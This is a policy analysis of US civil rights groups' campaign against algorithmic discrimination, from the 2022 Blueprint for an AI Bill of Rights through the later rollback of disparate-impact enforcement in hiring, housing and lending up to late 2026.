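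- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix mistakes.

The discrimination principle comes closest to what the coalition wanted. OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impacts, it covered disparate impact, the coalition's main concern.

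OSTP wanted organisations to test for disparities before and after putting a system into use. An organisation that found a disparity should document it and justify any continued use of the system. It should also compare several models and choose the one with "the least adverse impact". This is close to the search for less discriminatory alternatives in the agency memos, though OSTP did not say how much accuracy an organisation should give up for a fairer model. If the organisation could not reduce the disparity enough, it should reconsider using the system. This partly answers the critics who had told the federal standards agency that audits do not address whether a tool should be built.

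OSTP illustrated proxies, data that can stand in for race or another protected trait, with the example of a lender whose model charged people more to refinance a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college. The gap remained after researchers accounted for other credit factors. The lending memo had warned about this kind of data. OSTP advised developers to check whether each piece of data correlates with a demographic trait, and to remove proxies or at least avoid giving them undue weight. This is hard because many useful predictors, such as income, correlate with race to some degree, and OSTP set no threshold for how much correlation is too much.

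OSTP asked for more outside scrutiny than the lending memo did. It wanted researchers, journalists and auditors to have access to a system and samples of its data, and companies to be unable to withdraw that access without good reason. It also wanted organisations to publish the results whenever possible. The in-house testing team that the lending memo allowed would probably not meet this standard.

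The Blueprint's largest omission is instructions to agencies. OSTP wrote that it took no position on regulatory or legislative proposals, so the Blueprint contains no instruction for the EEOC to investigate hiring software or for the Labor Department to change its audits of contractors. It describes existing research programmes at the National Science Foundation but does not provide the "significant and immediate investment" the coalition demanded in its July letter. OSTP wanted developers to consult affected communities, which is different from giving civil rights groups seats on government advisory bodies.

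Agencies made some commitments alongside the Blueprint. Yu pointed out at the Brookings event that HUD had promised guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening tools, one of the housing memo's central requests. In its July 2022 memo, the working group had also asked for a categorical ban on certain police technologies, including predictive policing and facial recognition, but OSTP did not propose one.

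### The disclaimer

On the Blueprint's second page, OSTP said that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", so it creates no rights that a person could enforce in court. A tenant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected would still have to rely on the Fair Housing Act or another existing law. OSTP added that the Blueprint does not supersede or modify any existing policy. It therefore left in force M-21-06, the Trump administration's guidance on regulating AI, which the signatories had complained was still in effect.

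In the disclaimer, OSTP also wrote that the principles do not restrict "any lawful activity of a government agency", including policing, national security and intelligence work. It argued, for example, that telling people about a system could expose police sources and methods, and that national security work involves classified information that calls for different safeguards.

The word "lawful" matters because agencies still had to obey the Constitution and civil rights law. The Blueprint was not binding, so it could not have restricted the police even without this sentence. The sentence's effect was mainly political, as it gave police departments and security agencies an easy reason to ignore the principles. It is also hard to reconcile with OSTP's own examples of harm, which include wrongful arrests and an algorithm that kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods even when crime was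 higher elsewhere.

### Praise and objections

Two weeks after the launch, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2022) published a collection of favourable reactions. It included statements from five signatories of the July letter, namely the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society and the Lawyers' Committee, which called the principles "landmark". It also included statements from two software industry associations and three Democratic members of Congress. OSTP chose the quotations, so they show that these groups welcomed the Blueprint but reveal little about their doubts.

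Yu was more candid at the Brookings event. He called the Blueprint "a major step forward", partly because federal agencies needed the pressure. Biden's equity order had required them to write plans to address racial discrimination, and by Yu's estimate only a few of those plans mentioned technology. But he was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer, since people most need protection from the police and the security services. He accepted that the politics of the time probably required the disclaimer.

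Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society in New York, which had not signed the July letter, thought the exemption would embolden agencies that were already used to escaping scrutiny. He described how police use facial recognition to find a possible suspect and then show a witness that person's photograph along with pictures of similar-looking people. If the witness picks out the suspect, prosecutors can rely on the identification in court without ever mentioning the software, which leaves the defence no chance to challenge the facial recognition search that started the case.

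Greco also doubted that a human fallback would help much. If things go badly, he said, a judge is blamed for overriding a computer's sentencing advice but not for following it. The fifth principle calls for training and for people who can correct errors, but it cannot remove the incentive to follow the computer.

Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher, worried about relying on each agency to act. He argued that an agency that cares about a problem can write better rules than a single law for all of AI would, but if an agency is not interested, "you get nothing". He noted that nearly every agency had ignored a Trump-era instruction to report on its authority to regulate algorithms. Some agencies also lack the legal power to demand a company's data and code. Yu agreed that agencies needed more resources, but he defended the approach by sector. He said that a tenant rejected over an old eviction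 filing has a housing problem, and that the best remedy may be for courts to seal such filings before data brokers can buy them, which people who think only about AI would be unlikely to suggest.

Friedler argued for the Blueprint on the grounds that companies should prevent harm before anyone has to go to court. Much of what OSTP recommended, such as testing and monitoring, was already normal practice in software engineering, though testing for disparities was less common. One audience member hoped the Blueprint would follow the example of the 1973 report on computerised records, which led to the Privacy Act a year later. When a Senate staffer asked about turning the principles into law, Engler was less hopeful, saying he would not count on any of the AI bills then pending.

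### The campaign to make it binding

By 2023, the coalition's main demand was that the administration follow its own Blueprint. On June 13, 63 organisations wrote to the heads of OSTP, OMB and the Domestic Policy Council. Sixteen of them, counting renamed and sister bodies, had signed the July 2021 letter, including the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and Upturn. *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Leadership Conference published, asked OMB to make the Blueprint binding through its forthcoming guidance on the government's use of AI. It also asked OMB to update its older guidance on regulating AI, which the July signatories had complained about nearly two years earlier.

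In July, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order on AI, and some of the groups asked for more. On August 3, nine organisations sent Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris a letter, published by the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank. They wanted the order to require federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal grants to follow the Blueprint. Agencies would have 90 days to submit plans and a year to carry them out. The groups also wanted no exemption for law enforcement or national security. That would have reversed the part of the disclaimer that had troubled Yu.

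More than 60 groups repeated these demands on September 5, in a second letter from the Center for American Progress (2023). They said it would not be "sufficient to merely include" the Blueprint in OMB's guidance, although less than three months earlier many of the same groups had asked for little more than that.

Industry groups replied that a binding version would be too burdensome and would harm competition, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). The White House had described the Blueprint as a voluntary guide. The industry objection is stronger against rules for companies in general than against the coalition's main proposal, which covered government agencies and organisations that choose to take federal money. A private landlord or employer with no federal contract or grant would have been affected only if agencies also wrote new regulations,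 as the coalition urged.

The ACLU and Upturn did not sign the August or September letters, but each sent its own. The ACLU wrote to Harris on August 3. Four days later, Upturn (2023) asked for the order to push agencies towards rules and guidance for private companies that use algorithms in areas such as housing and hiring. Companies would regularly test their systems for disparate effects, as OSTP had recommended in the Blueprint, and would collect or estimate the demographic data needed for those tests.

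## Which demands were met, and which survive in 2026?

By January 2025, the Biden administration had acted on most of the coalition's demands, though rarely in full. It relied mainly on executive orders, guidance and enforcement priorities, which a new president can reverse without Congress. Donald Trump has since reversed most of them, but the main civil rights statutes remain in force.

The table lists what happened after July 2021 in order, but it does not show that the letter caused any of it, since many other groups wanted the same things.

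| Demand | By January 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI policy serve racial equity | Two executive orders; binding OMB rules on agencies' own AI | Orders revoked; OMB rules replaced |
| Seats on advisory bodies | One signatory's director on the national AI committee | First three-year terms over |
| Money for fairness research | A priority in the federal research plan, with no sum attached | No identifiable fund |
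| Guidance on hiring software | EEOC guidance in 2022 and 2023 | Removed from the EEOC's website |
| Tougher contractor audits | Auditors asked about AI from August 2023 | Race and sex audits lost their legal basis |
| New version of the 1978 hiring guidelines | Not begun | EEOC moving to rescind them |
| Accurate tenant screening | CFPB opinions, a public inquiry and HUD guidance | CFPB opinions withdrawn |
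| Liability for ad delivery | HUD guidance; Meta settlement | HUD under orders to reconsider disparate-impact cases |
| Fairness tests for credit models | CFPB statement on explaining refusals | CFPB proposal to drop disparate impact |
| Payday loan affordability checks | Not restored | Not restored |

### The White House

Biden left Trump's AI orders in place, despite the coalition's complaint, and added two of his own. The first, Executive Order 14091 of February 2023, renewed his racial equity programme. In comments to OSTP that year, the Leadership Conference pointed out that the order directed agencies to use all their powers against algorithmic discrimination, which the 2021 order had not mentioned.

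Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered AI much more broadly. It gave HUD 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing ads, and directed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on AI in hiring. The CFPB is independent, so Biden only encouraged it to act. The order required some AI companies to report on their most powerful models, but it imposed no new civil rights duties on landlords or employers.

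Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) had proposed two bodies that the order did not create. One was a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division that would test algorithms for discrimination, much as the department already sends undercover testers to landlords. The other was a working group to study how companies can find less discriminatory models.

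OMB set the strictest rules in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, which covered the government's own use of AI. Before using AI in ways that affected people's rights, an agency had to assess the likely impact and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to look for discrimination, reduce any it found and keep monitoring. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

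The Leadership Conference (2023) and its allies had supported most of these duties when OMB published a draft, but they thought the waivers gave one official too much power. They wanted every waiver to expire and a way to challenge a waiver if the system proved harmful. They also asked OMB to cover federal grants, because state and local governments make most decisions about public benefits.

M-24-10 was the closest the coalition came to getting the binding Blueprint it had campaigned for in 2023, but it lasted only four months past its compliance deadline. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's two equity orders and Executive Order 14110. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which encourages agencies to adopt AI faster. Agencies must still test and monitor "high-impact" systems, including those that affect civil rights, and provide human oversight. But OMB dropped the separate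 duty to assess a system's effects on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

### Advisory seats and research money

In the November 2021 letter on the National AI Advisory Committee, the ACLU and seven other groups asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to appoint people with experience in civil rights law and in reducing bias. They wanted such people on the committee's law enforcement subcommittee too. They did not propose candidates, partly because some of the groups never take positions on individual nominees.

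Raimondo appointed 27 members in April 2022. One was Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, which had signed both the July and November letters. Others included Frank Pasquale, a law professor known for his work on opaque algorithms, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had people on the committee, but the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn had none. The committee was still an improvement on the research task force the coalition had criticised in July 2021.

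The research demand is harder to judge because there is no reliable figure for what the government spent on AI fairness, or for any increase after the letter. Federal totals for AI research do not list fairness separately. The administration's 2023 update to its national plan for AI research called for investment in work on fairness, bias and accountability, and the Leadership Conference noted this with approval. But the plan sets priorities and contains no budget. The coalition had also wanted money to make the technology industry more diverse. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion.

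### Hiring

In May 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department each published guidance on hiring software and disability. The EEOC warned that an employer could break the law if its software rejected someone who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. A year later, the EEOC published guidance on race and sex discrimination. Upturn quoted the agency's warning that a company may be liable if it considers a less discriminatory algorithm but doesn't adopt it. Both EEOC documents explained existing law and created no new duties. The agency removed them from its website in January 2025.

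The contractor audits came closest to what the hiring memo had proposed. From August 2023, the Labor Department asked the companies it audited for information about the AI and algorithms they used to recruit, screen and hire. But the department's power to audit for race and sex discrimination came from Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. Trump revoked the order on his second day back in office.

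Contractors' duties towards disabled workers come from a statute, the Rehabilitation Act, so Trump could not revoke them. In its ACLU memo on hiring, the coalition had asked the Labor Department to raise its disability hiring goals to match those for federal agencies. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, the department instead gave contractors until September 21, 2026 to stop using the form on which workers and applicants disclose a disability. Without those answers, it is harder to tell whether a hiring tool puts disabled people at a disadvantage.

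The coalition also wanted the EEOC to investigate hiring software without waiting for complaints. In September 2025, the EEOC was reportedly planning to end investigations even of complaints based only on disparate impact. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a senior Democrat on the House labor committee, condemned the plan and noted that Trump had fired two of the commission's three Democrats. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that the EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, which had set out best practices for employers.

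The agency may soon have less data as well. The hiring memo had asked it to add disability to the workforce reports that large employers file every year. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported that the requirement is 60 years old and covers tens of thousands of private employers. The EEOC argues mainly that the reports burden employers, who spend millions of hours a year on the paperwork. The law firm Seyfarth called the reports the government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on American workforces. They give investigators an easy way to spot employers worth a closer look, though they can't prove that a hiring tool is unfair because they count only employees and not rejected applicants.

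Biden's agencies never started rewriting the 1978 hiring guidelines, and Trump's have begun abolishing them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, said it removed references to the guidelines from its own rules after the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. The removal took effect on July 31 and changed little in practice for private employers, according to NT Lakis, an employment law firm.

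The EEOC's own rescission of the guidelines matters more to private employers. National Law Review reported that the agency expected to finish the rescission in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. By early December, no final rule had appeared. The EEOC says its decision would not change how other agencies use the guidelines. The coalition had wanted tougher standards to replace them.

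### Housing and lending

The CFPB dealt with most of the housing memo's concerns about inaccurate tenant reports. In November 2021, it said companies break the Fair Credit Reporting Act if they match people to records by name alone. In January 2024, it objected to reports that leave out how a court case ended or include sealed records. The FTC and the CFPB also asked the public for information about tenant screening in February 2023. Companies did not have to respond, as they would have in the section 6(b) study the coalition had wanted.

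HUD published two guidance documents in May 2024, one on tenant screening and one on online advertising. It had promised the screening guidance about 19 months earlier, alongside the Blueprint. In the advertising guidance, HUD said, as requested in the housing memo, that a platform can violate the Fair Housing Act through the way its software delivers ads, though a court could still disagree.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including both opinions on background reports. Tenants can still sue over a careless report, but they can no longer cite those opinions as the CFPB's current position.

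The CFPB said in May 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their models are too complex to explain easily. This helps rejected applicants learn why they were turned down, but it does little about the lending memo's main concern, because a lender can give every one of them an accurate reason and still use a model with an unjustified disparate impact.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also proposed new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which the coalition had wanted regulators to encourage.

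### The argument over disparate impact

These reversals follow from Executive Order 14281, a broader order from April 2025. In it, Trump directed agencies to stop enforcing bans on policies with unintended discriminatory effects, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The order covered housing and credit as well as employment, and gave agencies 45 days to reconsider pending cases.

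The administration argues that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. To avoid a lawsuit, an employer whose test has unequal results by race might scrap it or change the pass mark to make the results more equal, and some applicants would then lose out because of their race. The Justice Department made this argument in a June 2026 opinion for the EEOC and concluded that the agency's guidelines pressure employers to discriminate.

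The opinion would also make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. An employer would only have to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice directly caused the unequal results and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer. Under this standard, employers could more easily defend a tool with the kind of irrelevant correlation the hiring memo had warned about.

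A group of former agency leaders has replied to the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact side by side for years. They also say the Justice Department relies too heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion. The majority ruled against the city but left disparate-impact law standing. Employers can take race into account to avoid liability only if they have strong evidence that they would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

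The coalition's best answer came before the opinion, in 2023, when Upturn cited research showing that there is almost always another model that is equally accurate and less discriminatory. An employer could switch to that model and apply it to everyone in the same way. Title VII already forbids the crudest way of evening out results, which is adjusting test scores by race.

This weakens the claim that employers must choose between hiring on merit and avoiding lawsuits. It does not fully answer the constitutional objection, because someone still has to compare the models' results by race before choosing one. The administration can call that choice race-conscious even if the software does not take an applicant's race as an input.

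### The laws that remain

The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. People can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves or use state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so employers still have a reason to test their software. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates the decision whether to test, and DLA Piper advised employers to keep monitoring.

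How much protection is left depends on the statute:

- **Title VII (employment):** Congress wrote disparate impact into the text in 1991, so no president can remove it.
- **Fair Housing Act:** the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.
- **Equal Credit Opportunity Act:** the text does not clearly mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has not settled the question, so the CFPB's rules matter more.
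- **Title VI (federally funded programmes):** since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact, so they depend on federal agencies.

The October letter's new demand rested on Title VI. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its civil rights rules would cover only intentional discrimination. The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act remain in force.

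### State laws and Congress

With federal agencies retreating, the coalition has more to lose if Congress overrides state AI laws. In 2025, the Leadership Conference opposed a proposal to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order cannot override a state law on its own, so Trump would still need the courts or Congress.

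The Lawyers' Committee supports the AI Civil Rights Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2024 that Congress has not passed. It would prohibit discriminatory algorithms in important decisions such as hiring, housing and lending, and require independent testing of algorithms before and after companies use them. It would make many of the proposals in the 2021 memos legal duties for private companies, and a later president could not revoke those duties.
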